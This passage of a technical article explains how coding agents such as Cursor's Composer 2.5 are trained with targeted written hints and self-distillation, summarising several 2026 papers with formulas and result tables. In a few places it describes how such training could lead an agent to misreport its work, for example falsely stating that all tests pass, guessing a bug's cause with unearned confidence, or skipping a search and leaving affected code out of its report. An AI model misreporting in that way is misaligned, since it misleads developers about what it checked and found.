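The best evidence for coding comes from Sun and colleagues, who had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 tasks each. Participants gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent solved 71% of the problems, compared with 85% for GPT-5, so its questions may have made up for its weaker repairs. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%.

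The benefit therefore carried over to people, but not completely. Questions that required work from the user stayed rare during training, but the trained agent asked real participants more of them than the untrained agent did. Some participants found its questions generic or excessive, and it could get stuck in a loop when they didn't have the details it asked for. A simulator that has the full bug description is a poor model of these users, because someone who writes "the export is broken" may be saving time or may not know anything more.

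### One message among hundreds

Even with an accurate grader and a realistic user, the whole rollout gets only one score. Suppose an agent writes 200 messages and one is confusing. If the communication score is the share of clear messages and has a weight of 0.1, that message lowers the reward by 0.0005. Under the invented length penalty, one extra unit of effort late in the session lowers the reward by about twice as much.

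A developer could increase the penalty by taking away the whole 0.1 if any message is confusing, but the score would still not show which message it was. If the penalty puts the rollout below the group's average, training makes all 200 messages less likely, including the 199 clear ones.

In its launch post for Composer 2.5, Cursor lists a confusing explanation by the model as an example of this problem and calls the final reward "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". Some of the noise cancels out over many rollouts, because clear messages also appear in sessions that score well. But Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, so most of the cancelling has to happen across different tasks, where the confusing messages also differ.

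## Correcting a single message with a written hint

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added targeted textual feedback, which corrects the one message that went wrong instead of relying on the score of the whole rollout. Cursor outlined the method in its launch post in May 2026, and Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) described it in much more detail that November in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Three of the five researchers work at Cursor, and according to the paper, Cursor used "a version" of these techniques for Composer 2.5. The paper's experiments used a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how much it improved Composer 2.5.

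A single correction takes five steps:

1. The agent completes a rollout as usual, without any hint.
2. A grader checks its messages and finds one that fails a criterion.
3. The training software inserts a short hint into the context just before that message, describing the improvement.
4. The software runs the model over the message twice, once with the hint in the context and once without. Each time, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each position.
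5. The software adjusts the weights so that the probabilities without the hint move towards those with it, for that message only.

The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. They have the same weights, so only the hint makes their probabilities differ. After enough corrections, the model should behave as if it had read the hint in users' sessions, where no hint is given. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

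The model never sees the hint while it works. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the training as pausing a rollout to inject the hint, but in Cursor's own example the model makes a mistake, receives an error and carries on working, which suggests that the rollout is not paused.

### The combined objective

Let c be the context before the failed message, h the hint, and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens the model wrote in that message. At token j, the student's and teacher's probabilities are

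Sⱼ = π(· | c, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Tⱼ = π(· | c, h, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

and training minimizes

L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ KL(Sⱼ ‖ Tⱼ)

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as high-scoring rollouts become more likely. The sum runs over the tokens of the failed message, and λ sets how much the correction counts. If several messages fail, each adds its own sum. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

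KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵢ S(i) ln(S(i)/T(i))

where i runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two sets are the same.

The software treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the divergence by teaching the model to ignore the hint, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out about its earlier version of the method. Frans and colleagues also scale the KL term by the number of tokens in the rollout. This limits the influence of long rollouts with large divergences, in which the model has often started to reason in circles.

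Frans and colleagues also keep a reward for each criterion in L_RL, so a rule about communication affects training in two ways, through an auxiliary reward for the rollout and through a hint placed at the message that broke the rule. The hint introduces the behaviour, and the reward helps the model keep and refine it. Once every message meets every criterion, the KL term disappears, leaving only ordinary reinforcement learning.

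*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes another way to combine the two signals, which is to subtract the KL from a rollout's reward before comparing the rollouts in a group. This reduces the correction to one number per rollout, so it no longer shows which token was at fault.

In its launch post, Cursor did not give the direction or weight of the KL, or say who wrote the hints or how it chose which messages to correct. In their own experiments, Frans and colleagues put the student first in the KL, as in the formula above, and tried several values of its weight, λ. They corrected the messages that failed a criterion, using a fixed hint they had designed in advance for each criterion. Cursor has not said which of these choices it made for Composer 2.5.

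### A call to a missing tool

In Cursor's example, the model calls an unavailable tool, receives a "Tool not found" error and then continues making valid calls. The hint begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists the tools the model can use.

The probabilities in this table are invented, and each tool name counts as a single choice. The last two columns show how much each choice adds to the KL divergence in each direction.

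| Next choice | Student | Teacher | KL from student to teacher | KL from teacher to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.491 | −0.124 |
| Valid tool | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.312 | 0.885 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.179 | 0.761 |

The KL from student to teacher, about 1.18, weights disagreements by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalizes the student for favouring something that is unlikely under the teacher, here the missing tool. *OPRD* (2026), which applies a similar method to coding agents, notes that this direction prioritizes tokens the student is likely to write. The KL from teacher to student, about 0.76, weights disagreements by the teacher's probabilities, so it mainly penalizes the student for giving too little probability to the valid tool.

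Both directions of the KL reach zero when the student matches the teacher, but they can change the student's probabilities differently along the way. Suppose the student gives the missing tool 0.90, the valid tool only 0.001 and everything else 0.099, while the teacher's probabilities stay the same. If training could adjust each option's score separately, the KL from student to teacher would at first push "everything else" up more than 25 times as hard as the valid tool. The KL from teacher to student would push up almost only the valid tool. The choice could therefore matter most for behaviour the model almost never shows. Frans and colleagues found that the two directions performed similarly in their experiments, but did not study the question in depth.

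Hübotter and colleagues show that minimizing the KL from student to teacher works like ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for every possible token, equal to ln(T/S). In the example, the advantage is −2.48 for the missing tool, 1.04 for the valid one and 0 for anything else. GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage, including those in the valid calls.

### Why the teacher does not rewrite the message

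The method is on-policy, which Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* defines as training the same model that generated the data. The teacher only gives new probabilities for the text the student wrote, so the student learns from its own mistakes in situations it actually reaches. If the teacher rewrote the message instead, the new version might contain a different tool call, and the results later in the rollout would no longer follow from it.

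Re-scoring also keeps the correction narrow. Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model's answer included n. They then gave the teacher the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's scores were similar to the student's for most of the answer and differed mainly where the code set the end of the range, even though the feedback didn't identify which tokens were wrong.

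Frans and colleagues compared re-scoring with rewriting. In one rewriting method, the hinted model wrote a replacement for each failed message, and the student trained on the replacements. That student solved 26% of coding tasks, compared with 33% for both re-scoring and a model trained without style criteria. Two other methods that relied on rewritten messages solved 20% and 14%. The researchers suspect that the rewritten messages contained actions that suited the style criteria but were worse for the code. Hübotter and colleagues also found that rewriting did worse, scoring 42.7% on programming problems compared with 48.8% for re-scoring, even though rewriting required generating twice as many answers.

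Re-scoring takes little time because a model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text. For Frans and colleagues, the main extra computation was one more pass of the model over each rollout. TechTalks reports that self-distillation needs two to four times as much computation as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But much of that is used to generate rollouts, which reinforcement learning requires anyway.

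*OPRD* describes re-scoring a whole failed rollout. The teacher sees general reminders about the task as well as reminders for single turns, and the loss covers everything the agent wrote. Cursor re-scores only one message, so its version is less likely to change messages that were already good.

### A confusing explanation

The same steps can correct a badly written message. Suppose a developer reports that a nightly job sometimes loses records. The agent finds the fault, fixes it and writes:

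> Race in the flush path: the ack fires before fsync, so the retry no-ops. Gated it on the barrier.

This may be accurate, but a developer who doesn't know that part of the code will struggle to follow it. The hint could be:

> Reminder: the user has not read this code. Say in plain words what went wrong, why it happened and what you changed.

Without the hint, the model might begin with "Race" half the time and "The job" one time in twenty. With the hint, it might begin with "Race" one time in twenty-five and "The job" six times in ten. The update makes the second opening more likely. After many such corrections, the model should tend to write something like this:

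> The job marked records as saved before they reached the disk. If the server restarted in between, the records were lost and the job did not retry. It now waits until the records are on the disk before marking them as saved.

The teacher never writes this version during training. After the first word, it has to continue from whatever the student wrote. Once the student has written "the ack fires before fsync", the teacher can make "which means that" more likely as the next words, but it can't remove the jargon. In a 30-token message, the KL might be 1.5 at the first token, 0.4 at each of two later points where an explanation could begin, and 0.01 at each of the other 27. More than half of the 2.57 total would then come from the first token. A wrong tool name is easier to correct because the whole mistake is in one choice.

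Frans and colleagues tested the method on the style of an agent's final message. They wrote yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the message included a markdown table, and had a language model judge each message against them. Training ran for 200 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 32 rollouts per task. The table shows how often the messages met six of the criteria, labeled as in the paper, and how many coding tasks the agent solved.

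| Criterion | No style training | Style rewards only | Hints only | Hints and style rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 0% | 0% | 77% | 85% |
| Solution description | 70% | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Approval | 0% | 0% | 25% | 55% |
| Bolded | 43% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Command ran | 0% | 0% | 1% | 64% |
| Suggest work | 3% | 20% | 44% | 85% |
| Coding tasks solved | 33% | 33% | 30% | 33% |

Rewards alone worked well for things the model already did often, such as describing its solution. They failed completely for three criteria that the model almost never met, because when every rollout fails a criterion, reinforcement learning has no successful one to reinforce. With hints, the model began to meet two of the three, and combining hints with rewards worked best on almost every criterion.

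These results show that hints can change how an agent writes without making its code noticeably worse, but not that users would prefer the new messages. For example, one criterion rewarded suggestions for further work, which participants in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* rarely took up. The criteria concern the form and content of a message, and the paper doesn't measure whether the message's claims are true.

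### Where the idea came from

Distillation usually means training one model to match another, often larger, model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that many AI companies now train a specialist for each subject and distil the specialists into a single model. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3's effort levels. Composer 2.5 learns from its hints without a separate teacher model. Hübotter and colleagues credit this idea to a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues, who had a model write with extra context and then trained the same model to imitate that writing without the context.

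According to *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), an outside audit of Cursor's launch post for a project to reproduce the method, a footnote in the post lists three papers from January 2026 as further reading: *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* and the paper by Hübotter and colleagues. TechTalks mentions only two. The audit found that Cursor cited the papers as background and did not say it had used any of their exact methods.

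Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They tested it mainly on 131 programming-contest problems with Qwen3-8B. After a failed attempt, the teacher's prompt included the error message or failed test. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the prompt also included that solution. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

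Both kinds of feedback helped. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the error output, 42.6% with only the model's own solutions and 48.3% with both. SDPO also worked without an explanation of what had gone wrong. On science questions and tool-use tasks, the teacher saw only a successful attempt at the same question, and accuracy averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Answers from models trained with SDPO were also, on average, less than a third as long as those from models trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated the same reasoning and got it wrong. The feedback was about correctness, not brevity, so a hint about one behaviour may also change how much a model thinks. The change was helpful here, but Frans and colleagues cite other work in which shortened reasoning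 was a harmful side effect of similar training.

Unlike Cursor's method, SDPO puts the feedback with the original question, corrects the whole answer and replaces the ordinary reward. Adding GRPO's signal to SDPO helped a model with 0.6 billion parameters but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Frans and colleagues found that rewards made hints more effective, perhaps because they used the hints to teach new habits of style. SDPO also worked best when the teacher changed more slowly than the student. When the two always had identical weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Frans and colleagues also used identical weights, which may have been safer because they corrected only the failed messages.

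*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a related approach. It is not one of the three papers in the footnote, but Frans and colleagues list it among the works they built on. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question, received a written critique from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried again. One method trained the Llama model to give its improved second answer on the first attempt, and another trained it to predict the critique.

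The first method is a form of rewriting, because the model learns from a newly written answer. Each second answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed, a correct second answer gets a weight of 0.75. Comparing second answers only with one another would work badly, because the model would have no difference to learn from if the critique made them all correct.

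On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, ordinary reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy from 5.8% to 37.3%. Training on second answers raised it to 80.2%, and predicting critiques raised it to 88.0%. The differences were much smaller on the MATH500 mathematics test, where ordinary reinforcement learning reached 52.6%, training on second answers 54.8%, and predicting critiques 56.7%. On a story-writing test that a language model scored from 1 to 10, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 6.83, training on second answers 8.80, and predicting critiques 8.40. This suggests written feedback can help with tasks that have no single right answer, such as explaining a fix.

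Training on second answers worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the critique's content mattered too. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so it may also have supplied knowledge that the learner lacked. By contrast, Cursor's hint about available tools supplies only a list that the harness already has.

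### What the model must already be able to do

A hint can't add a skill, because the teacher is the same model with more text in its context. The method works only if the model behaves better with the hint. Frans and colleagues express this as a condition on the advantage, which requires the teacher's choices to lead to a higher reward on average than the student's own in the situations the student reaches.

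Suppose the agent in the missing-tool example has a 53% chance of completing the task after a valid call and a 50% chance after anything else. Its average chance is 50.9% with the student's probabilities and about 52.6% with the teacher's, so a small step towards the teacher is an improvement. The teacher should also stay close to the student in other respects, or the update will change behaviour that needed no correction.

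Developers can test a hint before training by having the model write with and without it and comparing the average scores. Frans and colleagues recommend keeping only hints that raise the score. For example, a hint asking for plain words is useful if it raises the number of clear messages from 40 out of 100 to 70. If the number stays at 40, the student has nothing to learn from the teacher.

Hints can teach a model behaviour it doesn't show by default. Frans and colleagues gave a search tool a new setting for the number of lines to return. Before training, their model never used the setting, even with examples in the prompt. After training with a hint just before each faulty call, it used the setting and solved as many coding tasks as before. In another test, every message had to include a status report in the form of a poem. The model never learned to do this through ordinary reinforcement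 learning, but it did when hints were added.

The teacher doesn't have to be able to complete the whole task either. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one very hard programming problem at a time, updating it after each batch of failures. Even with feedback, the initial teacher solved almost none of the selected problems. On the nine hardest, training found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated attempts without training. The teacher could apparently improve some of the student's choices before it could write a complete solution.

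Stronger models seem to make better teachers. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model SDPO did worse than GRPO. Composer 2.5 is hundreds of times larger than that, so it is probably much better at using a hint. However, Cursor has not published how much the hints improved Composer's messages.

To follow a hint about communication, the model also needs the relevant facts in its context. If the hint tells it to list the tests it ran, it can find them in the command log. But if the hint tells it to explain a bug's cause and it hasn't found the cause, the hint could make a confident guess more likely. Training would then teach the student to guess too, unless the grader noticed.

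The same applies to effort. A hint such as "These tests have already passed and the code has not changed" could make an agent more likely to finish, because the evidence is in the rollout. A hint to investigate further could prompt another search, but the agent would still have to know where to look. Frans and colleagues kept a length penalty in the reward but tested no hints about effort, so their results don't show whether the method can improve effort calibration.

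## Choosing which message to correct and what the hint should say

Frans and colleagues could use one fixed hint per criterion because each fault and its remedy were in the same message. If a final message lacks a table, a hint to include one goes just before that message. Other faults begin earlier. Suppose an agent fixes the date in the export's file name by changing a shared function, but never searches for other code that uses it. Its final report leaves out the nightly email job, which also uses the function, so the report fails the disclosure criterion. A hint just before the report wouldn't help, because the agent hasn't found the email job. The hint belongs before the turn in which the agent moved on without searching.

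Several experiments from 2026 tested how to choose which message to correct and how to word the hint. They used open models with up to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than Composer 2.5 has.

### Where to correct

*HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had a model read each of its failed rollouts from start to finish, pick up to three turns that contributed to the failure, and write feedback for each. During training, the teacher then re-scored only those turns, with the feedback in its context. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL v3, which tests whether an agent calls software functions correctly over several turns. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task.

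| Training method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO, with rewards only | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback at every turn (OpenClaw-RL) | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Feedback on the whole failed rollout (SDPO) | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| HINT-SD, first faulty turn only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| HINT-SD, up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Correcting up to three turns beat feedback at every turn by 13.60 percentage points on BFCL v3 and 10.81 on AppWorld. It also took 37 seconds per training step instead of 85. In the same comparison on BFCL v3, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters beat the best alternative by 7.0 and 12.2 points, respectively.

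The 13.60 points may not all come from correcting fewer turns, because HINT-SD's feedback may also have been better. HINT-SD bases its feedback on the whole rollout, while OpenClaw-RL uses what happens immediately after each turn. The comparison with SDPO is a better test of correcting fewer turns, because both teachers saw feedback written in hindsight. SDPO re-scored the entire failed rollout and finished 11.1 points behind HINT-SD on BFCL v3 and 8.7 behind on AppWorld.

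Yeo and colleagues also inserted the same feedback, without any training, either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty turn. On BFCL v3, feedback at the start raised the success rate by 2.68 points, while feedback just before the faulty turn raised it by 8.67. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.44 and 2.16 points, respectively. This supports Cursor's decision to insert the hint next to the message that went wrong.

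Finding the faulty turn is harder when there is no visible error. When GPT-5.4-mini independently picked out faulty turns as a check, it chose the same turn for 85.4% of errors that a tool had reported, but for only 57.4% of mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the task. Allowing a difference of one turn raised these figures to 92.6% and 85.1%. Poor effort and poor communication usually produce no error message, so they are probably closer to the harder case. Using a stronger model to write the feedback may help, since success on BFCL v3 rose from 41.9% to 48.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote it instead of the model itself.

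Because some guidance applies to more than one turn, *OPRD*, published in October 2026, includes its reminder about the whole task in the teacher's context at every turn and each single-turn reminder only once. The task reminder might report that the agent's change applied cleanly but left two named tests failing. A single-turn reminder might tell the agent to stop retrying a search tool after a login error and search the files directly.

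The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-4B on 8,000 successful coding sessions and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. In the last stage, the model attempted new tasks without reminders. It learned to imitate its successful attempts, while a teacher that could see reminders re-scored the failed ones. Average success on three versions of SWE-bench was 36.6% at the start, 41.6% before the last stage and 47.9% after it. A 9-billion-parameter model went from 44.4% to 50.5% and then 55.9%. The last stage contributed about half of each gain, but the researchers did not run it without the teacher's reminders or compare it with GRPO, so we don't know how much the reminders themselves contributed.

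They tested the two kinds of reminder separately, but only by showing them to models while they worked. Each kind raised the success rate, single-turn reminders usually raised it more, and using both worked best. How much a model gained depended on whether it had learned to use reminders. The original model corrected or avoided the error in 45.8% of cases after seeing a reminder. Training on coding sessions raised this only to 49.3%, while the examples of following reminders raised it to 77.1%.

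*OPRD* also has some bearing on effort, since its reminders cover habits such as spreading a change to more files without evidence, or finishing without using the test results. On 200 validation tasks, total errors fell from 446 for the original model to 378 after training on coding sessions and 222 after the full training. Errors that follow an edit, which include both of those habits, fell the most, by 58.0%. The paper's single-turn reminders closely resemble Cursor's hints. It does not cite Cursor, but it does cite a paper by Hübotter and colleagues that Cursor listed as further reading.

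### What to say

A more informative hint can make training worse. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of hint on two customer-service tests, τ-bench retail and τ-bench airline, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained on the retail and shopping tasks and used the airline tasks to test whether the retail training carried over. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

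| What the teacher saw | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| A complete successful attempt by another model | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| The immediate result of the action | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| A short diagnosis, the immediate result and the outcome | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| No teacher (GRPO) | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |

When the teacher saw the complete attempt, the model did worse on every test than it had before training, and so did a 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran each training only once, but the drop appeared in all six comparisons. They explain that a teacher that sees the whole attempt favours actions that match it, even if those actions make no sense at the point the student has reached. Training a coding agent with a reference solution could cause the same problem. If the solution edits a file on its second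 turn, the teacher may favour an early edit from a student that hasn't yet found the bug.

To produce the diagnoses, the model read its finished rollout and wrote a short note on each turn that needed one. Each note described the mistake and could suggest a better action, but the teacher never saw the later turns. In one case, the student invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the lookup returned "user not found". A teacher that saw only this result mostly disagreed with the student about the customer's name. A teacher that saw the diagnosis mostly disagreed about using the lookup tool at all, which was the real mistake. Across all turns where the student chose the wrong tool, the share of the disagreement that fell on the tool's name rose from 2.2% with the result alone to 37.6% with the diagnosis.

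These notes worked well even though they could cover every turn. This suggests that reading the whole rollout before writing feedback may matter more than limiting the number of corrections. If so, it would also explain part of HINT-SD's lead over OpenClaw-RL.

The notes didn't have to be very accurate either. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and judged 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% wrong and 14.7% useless. Typical mistakes were relying on information the agent got only later, blaming the latest turn for an earlier error, and proposing an unsupported fix too confidently. A bad note changes the probabilities on one turn, but the student never has to copy it. When Liu and colleagues trained the model directly on the corrected actions from the same notes, it reached only 29.1% on the retail tasks.

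A complete solution has a similar drawback within a single answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 282 mathematics problems. The teacher received either a reference solution or a critique written by a 32-billion-parameter model, which was given both the reference solution and the student's answer. The critic copied each correct step word for word and rewrote the faulty ones. Average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem was 35.83% with the critique, 30.56% with the reference solution and 19.72% with GRPO.

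The 5.27 points are unreliable because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported each method's best result at any point in training, chosen on those same problems. The probabilities of individual tokens are better evidence for the explanation. Even when the student's answer was entirely correct, a teacher shown the reference solution gave lower probabilities to tokens throughout it, because the reference used different wording and a different method. A teacher shown the critique raised the probabilities of correct steps and lowered them sharply near the mistake. The critic had to copy out the correct steps for this to work, because when it wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher again lowered the probabilities of much of the correct work.

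The same could happen if a developer corrected an agent's report by showing the teacher an ideal one. Message A, the poor report on the date fix, says correctly that the agent switched to local time and falsely that all tests pass. An ideal report would phrase the correct part differently, and training would then discourage wording that was fine. A hint closer to the critique would be:

> Keep the sentence about local time, but replace "all tests pass" with "the 12 export tests pass".

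The fixed hints used by Frans and colleagues worked without quoting any of the message. Quoting may matter less when the hint is a style rule, because a rule contains no competing text.

### When a hint rewards stock phrases

A hint can also raise the probability of words that have little to do with the task. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer to a programming problem about binary strings in which the teacher rewarded the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as the choice of algorithm.

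Their remedy is to show the teacher an unrelated problem with the same feedback and the same answer. If a token is still likely, it probably doesn't depend on the problem. The adjusted score of a token y is

ln T(y) − ln S(y) − 0.1 × ln T′(y)

where S is the student's probability, T is the teacher's, and T′ is the teacher's with the unrelated problem in view. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of 0.8 under the unrelated problem and a task-specific word has 0.001. The last term adds about 0.02 to the score of the stock phrase and 0.69 to that of the specific word.

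The adjustment raised Qwen3-8B's average over four science subjects and a tool-use test from 66.0% to 67.0%, and its score on LiveCodeBench from 48.1% to 49.8%. OLMo-3-7B gained more, from 63.8% to 68.2%. The margins of error on the individual science and tool-use tests were 5 to 12 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Training took only about 1% longer. Strengthening the adjustment by raising the factor above 0.1 made LiveCodeBench results steadily worse.

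Shen and colleagues did not test agents that work over many turns. Their adjustment also fits communication less well than problem solving, because some good communication habits are meant to apply to every task. For example, a developer wants every report to name the tests the agent ran. Penalizing everything that stays likely under another task could weaken that habit as well as reduce padding.

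The comparison is still useful for checking a hint. A developer could replace the command log in the teacher's context with one that shows no test runs. If the hint "Say which tests passed" still makes "the 12 export tests pass" more likely, the hint trains the agent to make the claim without checking the log.

### What a local correction can miss

Correcting one message may leave an earlier bad decision untouched. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proved that purely local correction can settle on a worse policy. DAgger is an older method in which an expert guides a learner in the situations that the learner's own choices lead to.

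In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row, each between a, b and c. It earns 1 if its first choice is b and 0 otherwise. At first, the student picks each option with equal probability, so its average reward is 1/3. The teacher does the same, except that after a first choice of a, it chooses a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.25, 0.73 and 0.02. The student can't match this, because its design forces it to give b and c equal probabilities.

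Local correction compares the student and teacher separately at each step. They match on the first choice, so training doesn't change it. The student keeps choosing b a third of the time, and its average reward stays at 1/3.

Training on the whole sequence also counts the disagreement that a first choice of a leads to. Even when the student comes as close to the teacher as it can, the KL divergence after a is ln 2, or about 0.69. If p is the probability of choosing a first, the total to minimize is

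K(p) + p ln 2

where K(p) = p ln(3p) + (1 − p) ln(3(1 − p)/2) is the divergence between the student's and teacher's first choices. The slope of the total is ln(4p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 1/5. The other 4/5 is split equally between b and c, so the student chooses b 2/5 of the time and its average reward is 2/5.

This proves only that local correction can be worse in some cases. The teacher in the example also earns only 1/3, and the student earns more by avoiding the branch where the two disagree. If the reward were for choosing *a* first, the same whole-sequence training would lower the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

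Cursor kept the ordinary reward for the whole rollout, which would solve this example. Rollouts that begin with b score above the group's average and the others score below it, so training makes the student less likely to begin with a, even if the only hint is at the second step. With no correction counteracting this at the first step, the student would eventually stop choosing a, and its average reward would approach 1/2.

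The reward helps only if it reflects the consequences of the early choice. In the export example it doesn't, because no test covers the email job and the length penalty favours skipping the search. Cursor's reward is therefore a good answer to the objection for mistakes that tests catch, but a much weaker one for care and candour that no test measures. Putting the hint at the earlier decision is safer for those.

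Agrawal and colleagues also show that a step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose a student gives an excellent answer worth 1 in 5% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 45% and a bad one worth 0 in 50%, for an average of 0.275. The teacher gives these answers in 30%, 5% and 65% of cases, for an average of 0.325. The KL from student to teacher, the direction that Frans and colleagues used, mainly penalizes the student for giving the mediocre answer so often. In an idealized small update, about four-fifths of the probability taken from that answer goes to the bad one, and the average reward falls. A hint that makes the teacher better on average therefore doesn't guarantee that every update helps.

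They recommend a loss that weights disagreements by the teacher's probabilities and traces later disagreements back to earlier choices. Qwen3-8B trained with this loss solved 48.2% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. Each problem requires only one answer, so the result doesn't show how much the method would help over a long coding session. In *OPRD*, which used coding agents, the KL from student to teacher did slightly better than the reverse, with an average success rate of 47.9% compared with 46.7%. The direction of the KL seems to matter little in practice, but the concern about early decisions applies to any long rollout.

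### Shorter and more confident reasoning

Training with hints can make a model reason less and express less doubt, which matters for both of Cursor's goals. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition outside the training set, from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with full solutions in the teacher's context lowered performance by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the context included the solutions without the reasoning behind them.

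The amount of information in the teacher's context seems to be the cause. On 100 difficult problems, the DeepSeek model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens without help, including 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When given the full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. A student that imitates this confident style doesn't have the solution that justified it.

Kim and colleagues then penalized those words directly during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO, so losing the expressions of doubt appears to cause some of the harm. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar experiment without solutions. After training on 800 of their own correct answers, written under an instruction not to express doubt, two models' scores on the same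 competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so these are drops of only two and four problems, but they are consistent with the GRPO result.

The narrow range of training tasks helps explain why Hübotter and colleagues saw answers become both shorter and more accurate. Their chemistry questions came in six main types, and they trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO also raised the training score quickly while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, further shortening began to hurt the score, and on unfamiliar competition problems the model scored lower after SDPO than before it.

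Composer 2.5's very broad training makes this risk more relevant. But a list of available tools reveals far less than a full solution, and Cursor re-scores single messages rather than all of the model's reasoning. The risk would grow if hints contained conclusions, such as which module has the bug, because the agent could learn to name a cause before investigating. This would look like better effort calibration on easy tasks, and the harm would appear only on hard or unfamiliar ones.

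Reports to users could suffer too, because an agent that no longer writes "maybe" while it works may be less likely to tell the developer that its diagnosis is a guess. This is only a possibility, since Kim and colleagues measured reasoning, not reports. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can raise a model's stated confidence as its accuracy falls, so anyone who trains a model with both hints and such a penalty should watch for both effects.

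Hints don't always reduce useful work. With the short diagnoses, the average number of turns on the retail tasks fell from 10.5 to 9.6 while success rose, whereas GRPO increased it to 13.4. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, the models trained with hints wrote longer answers than the one trained with GRPO.

How often the teacher changes may also affect the result. Kim and colleagues found that a fixed teacher did better than even a slowly changing one, which amplified the loss of doubt because each more confident student became the next teacher. In *OPRD*, replacing the teacher with the current student four times during training worked better than never replacing it, and having the two share weights throughout worked worst. A teacher that changes occasionally seems safer when the hints are informative or the corrections cover long passages.

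### A procedure for choosing a message and writing a hint

The experiments in this section mainly measure task success, and none measures whether a user understood the agent. The τ-bench tasks include conversations with a simulated customer, but the score depends only on the final state of a database. The closest measure is IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer. Liu and colleagues' model scored 82.6% on it before training and 82.8% after. Frans and colleagues scored the messages themselves, but only for form and content. The procedure below therefore has good support for correcting mistakes in tool use and reasoning, but it is a reasonable guess that it would also work for communication or effort.

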